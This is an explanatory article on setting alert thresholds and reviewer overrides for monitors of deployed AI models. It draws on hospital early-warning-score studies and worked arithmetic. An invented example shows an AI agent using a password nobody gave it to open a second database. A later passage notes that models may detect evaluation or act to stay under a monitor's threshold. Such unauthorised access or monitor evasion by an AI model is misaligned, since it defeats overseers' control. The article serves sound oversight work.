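# Alert thresholds and reviewer override in the monitoring of deployed AI models

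## What is an alert threshold, and what counts as overriding it?

Organisations increasingly monitor AI models after deployment because tests before release cannot reproduce all the conditions of real use. The monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that scores the deployed system's behaviour, outputs or use for signs of failure. An alert threshold is the score at or above which the monitor raises an alert. The alert goes to a reviewer, the person who decides whether to act on it. A reviewer overrides the threshold rule when they make a different decision from the one it prescribes.

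### One case, from event to decision

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software on its own) to tidy a customer's database. Partway through, the agent finds a password that nobody gave it and uses it to open a second database. The monitor scores the session's log at 82 out of 100. This is above the company's threshold of 70, so an alert goes to a reviewer's queue with the log attached. The reviewer can act on the alert by stopping the agent and cancelling the password. She can also dismiss it, perhaps because she knows that the customer agreed to the wider access that morning, or pass it to someone with more knowledge or authority.

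If the monitor had scored the same session at 64, nobody would have received an alert. The threshold turns a graded score into a yes or a no, so sessions below it are equally invisible to the reviewer, whether they score 3 or 69. A score of 82 doesn't mean an 82% chance that something is wrong, unless someone has checked past scores against what happened.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that the ability to intervene depends on understanding when action is needed and having the control to carry it out. A reviewer who can read the log but cannot stop the agent lacks that control, and so has very little to decide.

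OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, outlines a real arrangement of this kind. OpenAI monitors activity on its services with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material). Its staff "may review" what these systems flag. The company can then warn a user, restrict what the user shares or close the account, and it reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. The wording leaves open whether a person sees every flag before a penalty, and the page gives no thresholds, alert counts or error rates.

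Developers build monitors to detect several quite different failures. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, sort the field into six categories on the basis of three workshops and 87 papers. Four kinds of failure within that field matter most for alerts:

- falling accuracy, often called drift, where a system that worked at release works less well later;
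- wrong or harmful outputs, such as invented facts;
- misuse by the people using the system;
- actions by agents that nobody authorised.

These problems appear at different scales. Detecting drift requires counting errors over days or weeks, whereas a single unauthorised command can be the whole failure. Some monitors therefore score single outputs, while others score sessions or windows of time. The human side of monitoring seems to lag behind the technical side. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

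### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose the monitor scores 1,000 sessions and someone later establishes the truth about every one. Each session then falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented.

| | Real failure | Sound session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are real failures, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of sound cases that it does flag, which is the remaining 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real failure, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

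So a monitor with fairly good sensitivity and specificity sends its reviewer three false alarms for every real failure it catches. This is hard to see from overall accuracy. The monitor classifies 94.7% of sessions correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of them.

The base rate does most of the damage, as the formula makes plain:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

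If real failures become ten times rarer, falling to 0.2% of sessions, the positive predictive value of the same monitor at the same threshold drops from 25% to about 3%. The monitor is no worse than before, but there are now far more sound sessions that could trigger a false alert for each real failure.

The table also includes information that an AI developer may not have. Reviewers who investigate all 65 alerts will learn the positive predictive value, but they won't find the four missed failures, because those sessions triggered no alerts. To estimate sensitivity, somebody has to examine sessions below the threshold or wait for the harm to be discovered in some other way. This is easier for hospitals, because they record a patient's death whether or not an alert came first.

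### NEWS2, the standing clinical example

An early-warning score is a number computed from a patient's vital signs or records that triggers a clinical response above a threshold. The score that appears most often in British research is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes it in full. The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires it in ambulance services and acute hospitals. According to NICE's *National Early Warning Score systems that alert to deteriorating adult patients* (2020), 139 of England's 140 acute hospital trusts had adopted or were adopting it by late 2019.

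NEWS2 is a score that staff calculate without machine learning. They measure six things: breathing rate, blood oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature, and level of consciousness, including any new confusion. They give each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from the normal range, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The total ranges from 0 to 20, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*.

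For example, a patient who is alert and breathing ordinary air might take 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and have an oxygen saturation of 95% (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 96 (1) and a temperature of 37.4°C (0). Her score is 5, although no single reading is extreme. If her systolic pressure were 112, she would score 4 and the prescribed response would be much milder. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) ties the responses to the score as follows.

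| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 on any single sign | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team, which reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests an urgent assessment by staff competent in acute illness |
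| 7 or more | Continuous | The nurse informs a doctor of at least specialist registrar grade; a team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer to higher-dependency or intensive care |

NEWS2 has several thresholds, and each one changes which staff respond and how quickly. A score of 5 is the key threshold, and most studies of NEWS2 alerts focus on it. At every level, an alert calls for a person to assess the patient and does not automatically trigger treatment.

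Real figures for the score show how a low base rate reduces the positive predictive value. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* tested a threshold of 5 on patients for whom health professionals had requested an ambulance. As a predictor of death within one day, the threshold had a sensitivity of 61.9%, a specificity of 76.0% and a positive predictive value of 1.4%. By the formula above, these figures imply that only about one patient in 180 died within the day.

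In the same study, the alert's measured performance depends on which outcome counts as a failure. When the outcome is death within 30 days, positive predictive value rises to 12.8% and sensitivity falls to 42.4%, with no change to the score or the threshold. But this measure counts an alert as a false alarm if it led to timely treatment and the patient survived. Evaluators of a monitor for AI agents would face the same problem if they counted only completed harms, since an agent that a reviewer stopped in time has done none.

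### The two directions of override

A reviewer can depart from a threshold rule by dismissing an alert or by escalating without one, when the score is below the threshold. Clinical papers usually use "override" to mean only dismissal. A dismissal may clear away a false alarm or miss a real failure, and an escalation without an alert may catch a failure that the rule did not flag or create a false alarm.

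The Royal College of Physicians makes it easier to override a low score than a high one. Concern about a patient "should always override" a low score, and any attending professional who thinks it necessary may escalate care. A professional who thinks the score exaggerates the illness should take the decision to a more senior colleague, and the reasons for not escalating should be recorded in the notes. This asymmetry makes sense if a missed deterioration does more harm than an unnecessary visit, as it generally does on a hospital ward.

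*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study of an acute respiratory unit, reports that hospitals may be less strict in practice. They may let ward nurses of a certain seniority stand down alerts at a score of 5 or above on their own judgement, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place. They do this because there are so many alerts. The Royal College of Physicians estimates that about 20% of observation sets in a typical large British hospital may reach 5 and about 10% may reach 7, yet it also reports that experience has eased early worries about workload. Nurses filtering out alerts before they reach a doctor could explain why those worries eased despite the volume. A heavy load may also lead reviewers to give less attention to each alert, an effect known as alert fatigue.

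Escalation without an alert matters most where the score is known to miss signs of deterioration. NEWS2 adds the same 2 points however much extra oxygen a patient needs, so the oxygen needs of a patient with COVID-19 can rise rapidly while the score barely changes. Guidance on the Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* page therefore tells staff to call a competent decision-maker at any increase in oxygen requirement, whatever the total score. People other than the assigned reviewer can also escalate a case. Under Martha's Rule, which NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme October 2025* (2025) covers, worried staff, patients and families can all ask for a review by a different team. NHS England presents the scheme as a way to raise the sensitivity of the whole system. Similarly, user reports can bring cases to OpenAI's attention that no classifier flagged.

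Every count of overrides depends on what the rule prescribed. If a NEWS2 score of 5 requires an urgent assessment, a doctor who examines the patient and leaves the treatment unchanged has followed the rule, while a nurse who cancels the visit has overridden it. A study that counted every alert without a change of treatment as a dismissal would not distinguish between the two. The same ambiguity arises in AI monitoring, where one rule may require a reviewer to look at a session and another may require them to suspend an account. Two override rates are comparable only if the rules behind them require the same action.

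### What hospital evidence can stand for

Judging a threshold and its reviewers together requires the score, the reviewer's decision and the later outcome for each case. Hospitals routinely keep all three. The NEWS2 chart has space for both the score and the response, and the software that NICE reviewed calculates scores and sends alerts automatically. In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) could therefore examine alerts at the key thresholds together with patient outcomes for a cohort of 100,362 at one English hospital.

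*A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* used a still larger set of 251,266 adult admissions to five hospitals. NEWS2, the revised score, had introduced a separate oxygen scale for patients at risk of a particular kind of respiratory failure. Among 48,898 such patients, NEWS2 separated those who died within 24 hours from the rest slightly less well than its predecessor, scoring 0.860 against 0.881 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Researchers could find this difference only because they had outcome records. The difference is not enough to judge whether the revision was a mistake, because the revision also aimed to prevent harm from too much oxygen.

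AI developers seldom publish anything comparable, although some have published accounts of single incidents. Rao and colleagues describe an immature system for sharing information. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they tell it, and activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share. Public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria, and participants complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues also suggest that people may be overlooking relevant research on monitoring outside AI, which is a fair reason to look at hospitals.

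When a hospital study tests a score used to monitor patients, it applies to AI monitoring by analogy, with the patient in place of the AI system and the nurse or doctor in place of the reviewer. The arithmetic of the two-by-two table carries over exactly, because it holds for any alert. Findings about human judgement carry over only as far as the situations are alike. A doctor can gather fresh evidence at the bedside, while the reviewer of an AI session may have only the log that the monitor already scored. A patient's pulse also does not change in order to stay under a threshold, but an AI model's behaviour might. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models detect when they are under evaluation, and they list deceptive behaviour among the things that are hard to monitor. A sensitivity measured on patients may therefore overstate how well a monitor would catch a model, or a user, that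 tries to avoid notice.

Gaube and colleagues construct an example in which an AI tool reads head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews what the tool flags. In a layer of oversight above them, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, a safety officer watches the tool for drift, and software flags probable misdiagnoses. If the tool misses a bleed and one of these people catches it, a person has detected the failure of a deployed AI system, so the example applies directly rather than by analogy.

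Both kinds of evidence can come from the same hospital, even the same scan. A flag on a scan can mark a possible bleed in the patient or a possible error in the AI's diagnosis. A study's classification depends on which of these, a problem with the patient or with the AI, its alerts were meant to detect. NEWS2 alerts are always meant to detect problems with the patient, so the results of even large NEWS2 studies apply to AI monitoring only by analogy.

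## How does moving the threshold trade missed failures against false alarms?

Lowering an alert threshold keeps every existing alert and may add new ones, because any case that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. Sensitivity and the false positive rate can therefore only rise or stay the same. If the threshold is raised, both can only fall or stay the same. The number of extra false alarms for each additional failure caught depends on how well the score separates failing cases from sound ones.

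### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, sensitivity on the vertical axis, and one point for each threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too high for any case to reach and the monitor flags nothing, to the top right corner, where every case reaches the threshold and the monitor flags everything. An uninformative score would follow the diagonal between these corners, because any threshold would flag the same share of failures as of sound cases. The curve for a useful score bows above the diagonal, towards the top left.

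Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve. Moving the threshold cannot increase sensitivity without also increasing false alarms. That requires a better score, which has a different curve. In *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, a study of emergency admissions at one site, machine-learning models raised fewer alerts per day than NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, at all but the highest levels of sensitivity. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* describes a score for respiratory patients that also uses trends and variability in their readings. Compared with NEWS2, it could reduce either false alarms or missed deteriorations, depending on the threshold a hospital chose.

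Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, also called the C-statistic. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. NEWS2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on this measure among patients at risk of respiratory failure.

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, argue that the area under the ROC curve is a poor guide when failures are rare, because it averages over thresholds that no hospital would use and leaves out the base rate. They compare two invented scores. One has an area of 0.93 and, at its best usable threshold, catches 85% of deteriorations with 16 alerts a day per 100 patients. The other has an area of 0.88 and catches 70% with six alerts. Their curves cross, so neither score is better at every threshold, and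 a ward with few staff might well prefer the second.

A small shift on the graph can also mean many more false alarms. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give the example of a test with 99% sensitivity, used where the base rate is 2%. If its specificity falls from 99% to 96%, the point moves only slightly to the right, but the positive predictive value halves from about 66% to 33%. They recommend that evaluators report sensitivity at each threshold together with the positive predictive value, the alert rate or the number needed to evaluate (the number of alerts staff must investigate to find one real case).

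### Two thresholds for 100,000 sessions

Suppose an AI company's monitor scores 100,000 sessions a day, of which 20 are real failures. The company is considering two thresholds for the same score. The numbers are invented and describe alerts before any reviewer has judged them.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real failures flagged | 18 | 12 |
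| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Failures seen if staff read at most 200 alerts, picked at random | 3.5 | 12 |

With unlimited staff, the loose threshold is better at finding failures. But if staff can read only 200 alerts a day, they see about a fifth of the loose threshold's alerts and so about a fifth of its 18 failures. Under the strict threshold, they can read all 112 alerts and see all 12 failures. Staff therefore see fewer than a third as many failures under the loose threshold, and would need to read about 680 alerts a day to see as many as under the strict one.

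This result depends on staff picking alerts at random. If they started with the highest scores, the first 112 alerts on the loose list would be the alerts on the strict list. They would see the same 12 failures and have time for 88 more alerts. The number of alerts that staff can read would then act as the threshold, and the official threshold would hardly matter. Sorting works this well only if the score can finely rank the cases above the threshold. If a monitor reports only "flagged" or "not flagged", staff have to pick alerts at random or read them in the order they arrived.

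Averages also understate how many extra alerts the loose threshold produces for each extra failure it catches. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds about 906 alerts and catches only six more failures, or 151 alerts for each extra catch. The decision to lower the threshold should depend on this figure. Some companies might accept the loose threshold's average of about 57 alerts per real failure, but that average includes 12 failures the company would have caught anyway.

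### The cost rule

Whether 151 alerts is too many depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let C_FP be the loss from a false alarm and C_FN the loss from a miss, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss. Let p be the calibrated risk that a session is a failure. Calibrated risks match observed failure rates, so about 2% of sessions given a risk of 2% are failures.

If the monitor raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the alert is false with probability 1 − p. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Alerting is at least as cheap when

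(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

alert when p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* instead infers the relative harm from the threshold. If a man would accept a prostate biopsy at a risk of 20%, but not below it, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general problem of making decisions when different errors carry different penalties, including how to avoid setting penalties that are economically incoherent.

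Both medical papers use the same ratio to compare whole systems by their net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p_t ÷ (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of cases and p_t is the risk threshold from the cost rule. The formula counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Suppose the AI company considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes p_t 1%. Per 100,000 sessions, the strict threshold then has a net benefit equivalent to about 11 caught failures, and the loose one about 8. If a miss is 199 times as bad, the loose threshold has the higher net benefit, at about 13 compared with 11.5. The two are equal when a miss is 150 times as bad as a false alarm, because the loose threshold adds 150 false alarms for each extra failure it catches.

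The base rate matters because it affects p. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best decision depends only on the frequency of failures times their cost, relative to the same product for sound cases. When failures are rare, making them ten times rarer has almost the same effect on the best threshold as making each one a tenth as costly. A company can therefore justify many false alerts about a very rare failure only if the failure is correspondingly serious.

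### What the rule leaves out

The cost rule is applied to one case at a time and gives every false alarm the same weight. That weight is wrong once the queue is full, because a false alert then not only takes up the reviewer's time but also keeps a real alert from being read. A company that considers one miss as bad as 200 false alarms would choose the loose threshold under this rule. If its staff could review only 200 randomly chosen alerts a day, it would then see about eight fewer failures than under the strict threshold.

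*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care alerts, set the risk threshold by the target share of patients to flag, a proxy for available staff time. It also accounted for doctors who act without an alert, crediting the model only with cases that routine care would have missed. A miss by the monitor does less harm than a miss by the whole system, because a doctor may still catch the case. The same correction for failures caught without an alert would apply to an AI company whose users report many of the failures that its monitor does not flag.

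A team can calculate a threshold from the number of alerts its staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of a 20-bed intensive care unit where software recomputes each patient's score six times a day, which makes 120 chances for an alert. If 5% of scores trigger one, the unit gets six alerts a day. If staff will tolerate only two, the alert rate can be no higher than 1.7%, even if the cost rule gives a higher rate.

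The rule also ignores how one alert affects the next. A second alert about a patient whom a doctor has just examined usually adds little, yet it causes another interruption. Repeated alerts can also cause alert fatigue, which *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of software for predicting sepsis, treats as a core challenge. Where it sets in, a false alarm raises the chance of missing the next failure, and C_FP must include that added risk. C_FP then depends on how many false alarms came before, which a single fixed ratio cannot represent.

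### NEWS2 across a whole hospital

Pankhurst and colleagues measured this trade in hospital records by evaluating every NEWS2 threshold at the 1,269-bed Queen Elizabeth Hospital Birmingham. For their main analysis, they took the first score from each patient in each 24-hour period and checked whether the patient died or had an unplanned admission to intensive care within the next 24 hours. They excluded patients already in intensive care, patients with a decision against attempting resuscitation, and the first day of planned admissions.

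Staff recorded NEWS2 throughout the study, but the hospital's alerts still used an older score. Treatment can make a correct warning look false by preventing the event it predicted. NEWS2 alerts did not trigger such treatment, but the older score's alerts may have in some cases.

Only 580 of the 258,678 first scores preceded a death or an unplanned admission, a rate of 0.22 per 100 patient-days. The table shows four of the thresholds. The first three result columns are based only on first scores, and the last two are based on every score that staff took.

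| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Daily alerts per 100 patients, all scores | Full-time clinicians needed per 100 beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.0% | 79.3% | 0.7% | 117.6 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 46.2% | 94.8% | 1.9% | 37.6 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 26.4% | 98.6% | 4.0% | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 12.9% | 99.6% | 6.5% | 4.4 | 0.9 |

At the key threshold of 5, NEWS2 missed more than half of the events, and staff would have had to assess 52 patients to find one who had an event. Around this threshold, each extra 10 percentage points of sensitivity doubled the rate of alerts from first scores. Even at a threshold of 9, where NEWS2 missed seven out of eight events, more than nine out of ten alerts were false. No threshold makes NEWS2 both sensitive and precise in this population, because changing the threshold only trades one for the other.

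Each extra event caught again required more alerts than the average suggests. Among the first scores, lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 added 9,969 alerts and caught 115 more events, or about 87 additional alerts for each extra event.

The same counts show how much worse than an unnecessary assessment a miss must be to justify the standard threshold of 5. NEWS2 does not estimate risk, but about 0.8% of patients with a first score of exactly 5 had an event, compared with about 0.4% of those with exactly 4. A threshold of 5 therefore suits a hospital that considers a miss roughly 125 to 250 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. That seems reasonable if a miss means a preventable death. But the harm of a miss is only the harm that a response would have prevented, and Pankhurst and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how many lives these responses save, so they could not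 calculate a best threshold.

Pankhurst and colleagues' staffing figures assume that each alert takes one hour of a clinician's time, an estimate they took from a single Dutch study of a specialist team. They offer the figures as a guide to scale. If staff responded only once a day to each patient, a threshold of 5 would require 2.6 clinicians per 100 beds instead of 7.8. They still concluded that they would not support applying that threshold to all the hospital's inpatients.

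Their results come from one hospital and depend on which patients were included. Of the 1,076 deaths outside intensive care, 943 were of patients with a decision against resuscitation. Excluding these patients lowers the event rate and therefore the positive predictive value. The exclusion is sensible for judging whether an alert could lead to intensive care, but it makes NEWS2 look worse than in studies that include such patients.

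### More frequent scoring, more alarms

At a threshold of 5, counting only each patient's first score of the day produced 5.3 alerts per 100 patients, while counting all scores produced 37.6. Staff took an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day, but alerts rose sevenfold because nurses measure sicker patients more often. The number of alerts therefore depends on how often the monitor scores patients as well as on the threshold.

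van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, tested this on surgical wards. Their patients wore wireless sensors that took readings every minute, and nobody treating them saw the data. The researchers then simulated the alarms that an early-warning score would have raised if a computer had calculated it at different intervals. They analysed 46 patients, 14 of whom had a total of 15 complications.

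| Threshold | Alarms per patient per day, scored hourly | Alarms per patient per day, scored every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 |

On a ward of 30 patients, a threshold of 5 would produce 36 alarms a day with hourly scoring and 930 with scoring every minute. Sixty times as many scores would produce only about 26 times as many alarms, because readings a minute apart tend to be similar. A score that hovers near the threshold can cross it many times in an hour, and averaging the readings over the hour removes most of these crossings.

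More frequent measurement helped to find complications. Hourly scoring with the threshold of 5 gave an alarm in the 24 hours before 10 of the 15 complications (67%), compared with 27% for the nurses' own measurements, taken about three times a day. But 83% of the hourly alarms were false, compared with 54% of the alarms from the nurses' measurements. Van Rossum and colleagues suggest limiting automatic alarms to at most once an hour.

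With only 15 complications, catching or missing one more would change the sensitivity by almost seven percentage points, so the alarm counts are more informative than the sensitivities. Other equipment may produce fewer alarms, though, because these sensors recorded breathing rates that averaged 9.4 breaths a minute above the nurses' figures, which would have raised many scores.

In *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Wearable Remote Patient Monitoring Device*, Itelman, Shlomai and colleagues (2022) fitted wearable monitors to patients on two general wards of an Israeli hospital. Doctors considered these patients at high risk of deterioration. The monitors took readings every five minutes, and the researchers later applied three sets of alert criteria to the data from 217 patients, 24 of whom had deteriorated. One set was the clinical team's "wish list" of what it would expect from such a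 device.

| Criteria | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 67% | 22% |
| ABCNO, a score based on breathing, circulation and other signs | 75% | 16% |
| Staff wish list | 100% | 0% |

The wish list flagged all 24 patients who deteriorated and all 193 who did not. This puts it in the top right corner of the ROC graph, and a patient it flagged had an 11% chance of deteriorating, the same as the base rate. The staff had presumably chosen signs that would worry them in a single reading. But each patient had more than 500 readings over an average of 48 hours, and one short run of abnormal values counted as an alert.

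NEWS did no better than chance on this measure. It flagged 67% of the patients who deteriorated and 78% of those who did not, which puts it below the diagonal. With only 24 deteriorations, the higher rate among patients who did not deteriorate could be due to chance. The wish list's alerts came an average of 40 hours before staff noticed the deterioration, but this is less impressive than it looks, because criteria that flag everyone soon after admission will always seem to give plenty of notice.

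These findings are about patients, but the arithmetic of repeated scoring also applies to AI agents. Suppose a monitor scores every command an agent runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound ones. If these errors were independent, a session of 200 sound commands would have an 18% chance of at least one false alert. A false positive rate of 0.1% per session would be a far stricter standard, so a developer who quotes a rate needs to give its unit.

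### A threshold table from deployed AI agents

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) gives a comparable table for AI agents, so it applies directly to AI monitoring. The paper describes software that combines 20 signals from a group of agents, such as how often their tool calls succeed, into a health score from 0 to 100. The software forecasts the score eight hours ahead and warns of degradation. Liu tested several alert thresholds on past data and reported precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). The false positive rates below are calculated from Liu's counts.

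| Alert threshold | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.475 | 0.38 |
| 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.320 | 0.20 |
| 5.0 | 0.74 | 0.085 | 0.03 |

Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 5.0 increased precision from 0.64 to 0.74 but reduced recall from 0.32 to 0.085. At the higher threshold, the monitor missed more than nine in ten cases of degradation, and about a quarter of its alerts were still false alarms.

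The direction of this trade is believable, partly because recall can never rise when a threshold becomes stricter, but the precision figures are much less trustworthy. Of the 19,458 cases in the table, 53% count as degradation, so a monitor that raised alerts at random would have a precision of 0.53. Liu's software reached only 0.58 at the loosest threshold. If degradation affected one case in 100 instead of about one in two, the recall and false positive rate measured at the threshold of 5.0 would give a precision of about 0.025.

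It is also unclear what the table counts as degradation. Elsewhere the paper reports two, four or nine degradation events over 15 days, which is hard to reconcile with more than 10,000 cases. It identifies those events by falls in the software's health score. If the table does the same, it measures how well the software predicts its own score, which can fall even when an agent hasn't done its work badly.

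Liu, the sole author, works for a technology company and developed the framework being tested. Liu acknowledges that testing on past data may have let information about the outcomes influence the forecasts, and that neighbouring forecasts are not independent. The headline result is that the best of the three forecasting methods predicted the direction of change correctly in 76.8% of cases, but that method predicted a fall every time, and the score fell in 76.8% of cases.

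## What happens to sensitivity and specificity when a person's judgement is added to the score?

The effect of adding a person depends on how good their judgement is and on the rule that combines it with the alert. Organisations can choose between three basic rules:

- Both must agree. The reviewer sees only alerts and may dismiss them, so the organisation acts only when the monitor and the reviewer both think that something is wrong.
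- Either suffices. The organisation acts on every alert, and also whenever a worried person escalates without one.
- Full discretion. The reviewer weighs the alert or score together with other evidence and can depart from it in either direction.

### The arithmetic of the two fixed rules

Let s_M and s_R be the sensitivities of the monitor and the reviewer, and f_M and f_R their false positive rates. Suppose their errors are conditionally independent, so that the reviewer is equally likely to miss a real failure whether or not the monitor missed it, and equally likely to raise a false alarm on a sound session whether or not the monitor did.

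| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | s_M × s_R | f_M × f_R |
| Either suffices | 1 − (1 − s_M) × (1 − s_R) | 1 − (1 − f_M) × (1 − f_R) |

If the score and the reviewer must both flag a session before anyone acts, sensitivity falls because either one can miss a failure, and false alarms fall because both would have to flag a sound session by mistake. If a flag from either is enough, sensitivity rises because their miss rates are multiplied together, but specificity falls because each adds its own false alarms.

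In the example of 100,000 sessions and 20 failures, the loose threshold caught 18 failures and raised about 1,000 false alerts. Suppose a reviewer reads all these alerts with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. On average, the reviewer would confirm 14.4 of the 18 failures and wrongly confirm about 50 of the false alerts.

Now suppose customers and staff can also report problems. Their reports find 30% of failures and wrongly flag 0.1% of sound sessions. If the company acts on every alert and every report, the miss rate is 10% × 70%, or 7%.

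| Arrangement | Failures caught | Sensitivity | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 18 | 90% | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Monitor and reviewer must agree | 14.4 | 72% | 50 | 22% |
| Monitor or report suffices | 18.6 | 93% | 1,099 | 1.7% |
| Reviewed alerts, plus all reports | 16.1 | 80% | 150 | 10% |

The strict threshold catches 12 failures with 100 false alerts, while the loose threshold with a reviewer catches 14.4 with 50. The reviewer improves both figures, which no change of threshold could do, by bringing new information.

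Reports catch 0.6 failures that the monitor misses, and add 99 false alarms. When a reviewer is dismissing alerts, reports catch 1.7 additional failures, because they can also catch failures that the reviewer wrongly dismissed. This assumes that the reports are independent of both the monitor's errors and the reviewer's.

Even if the errors are not independent, a reviewer who sees only alerts cannot raise sensitivity above the monitor's 90%, and a company that acts on every alert cannot reduce false alarms by inviting reports.

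### Full discretion and the likelihood ratio

A reviewer with full discretion needs a way to weigh the alert against everything else they know. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how often it appears among failures divided by how often it appears among sound sessions. At the loose threshold, an alert has a likelihood ratio of 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. The absence of an alert has a ratio of 10% ÷ 99%, or about 0.1. If the monitor's result and the reviewer's own evidence are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply:

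odds of failure = base odds × likelihood ratio of the monitor's result × likelihood ratio of the reviewer's evidence

The cost rule says to act when the odds of failure are at least C_FP ÷ C_FN, the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. Rearranging gives the strength of evidence that the reviewer needs:

act when the reviewer's likelihood ratio ≥ (C_FP ÷ C_FN) ÷ (base odds × likelihood ratio of the monitor's result)

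Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. After an alert, the reviewer should act if their own evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.56, so they should dismiss the alert only if what they find is reasonably reassuring. Without an alert, they need a ratio of about 500. The second threshold is about 890 times the first, and that factor depends only on the quality of the alert, not on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an equivalent formula for a person who receives a yes-or-no alert.

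The same calculation shows when each fixed rule makes sense. Dismissing alerts avoids 950 false alarms but misses 3.6 failures, or one failure for every 264 false alarms avoided. If a miss is more than 264 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act on every alert, whatever this reviewer thinks. A report without an alert has a likelihood ratio of 300, which is below the required 500. It would be enough if a miss were 199 times as bad as a false alarm, because the required ratio would then be about 250.

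These figures are the same for every alert, whatever its score. A session that scores 99 out of 100 is usually more suspicious than one that scores 71, so a reviewer who sees the score can use a likelihood ratio for that score instead of one for alerts in general.

### How much a person can add

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the most a person could gain from an alert, assuming that the person and the alert system make independent errors and that the person weights the two sources of evidence perfectly. They measured the ability of each by d′, the number of standard deviations between the average evidence for real cases and for sound ones. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.76.

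| Person's d′ | Alert's d′ | Best combined d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | about 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | about 2.06 |

Adding a person's judgement to the alert helps most when the two are about equally good. If the alert is much better, the person adds almost nothing, even with perfect weighting. Reducing the score to a yes or a no also loses some of the possible gain. Two equally good parties who shared their full evidence would reach about 1.41 instead of 1.3.

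A person and an alert together can do worse than the better of the two would alone if the person trusts a poor alert too much or a good one too little. Meyer and Kuchar describe experiments in which people changed how much evidence they required when an alert appeared, but generally by less than they should have. In one condition with a highly reliable cue, they relied on the cue too much and neglected what they could hear, although what they heard was the better evidence.

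### The best threshold for a monitor with a reviewer

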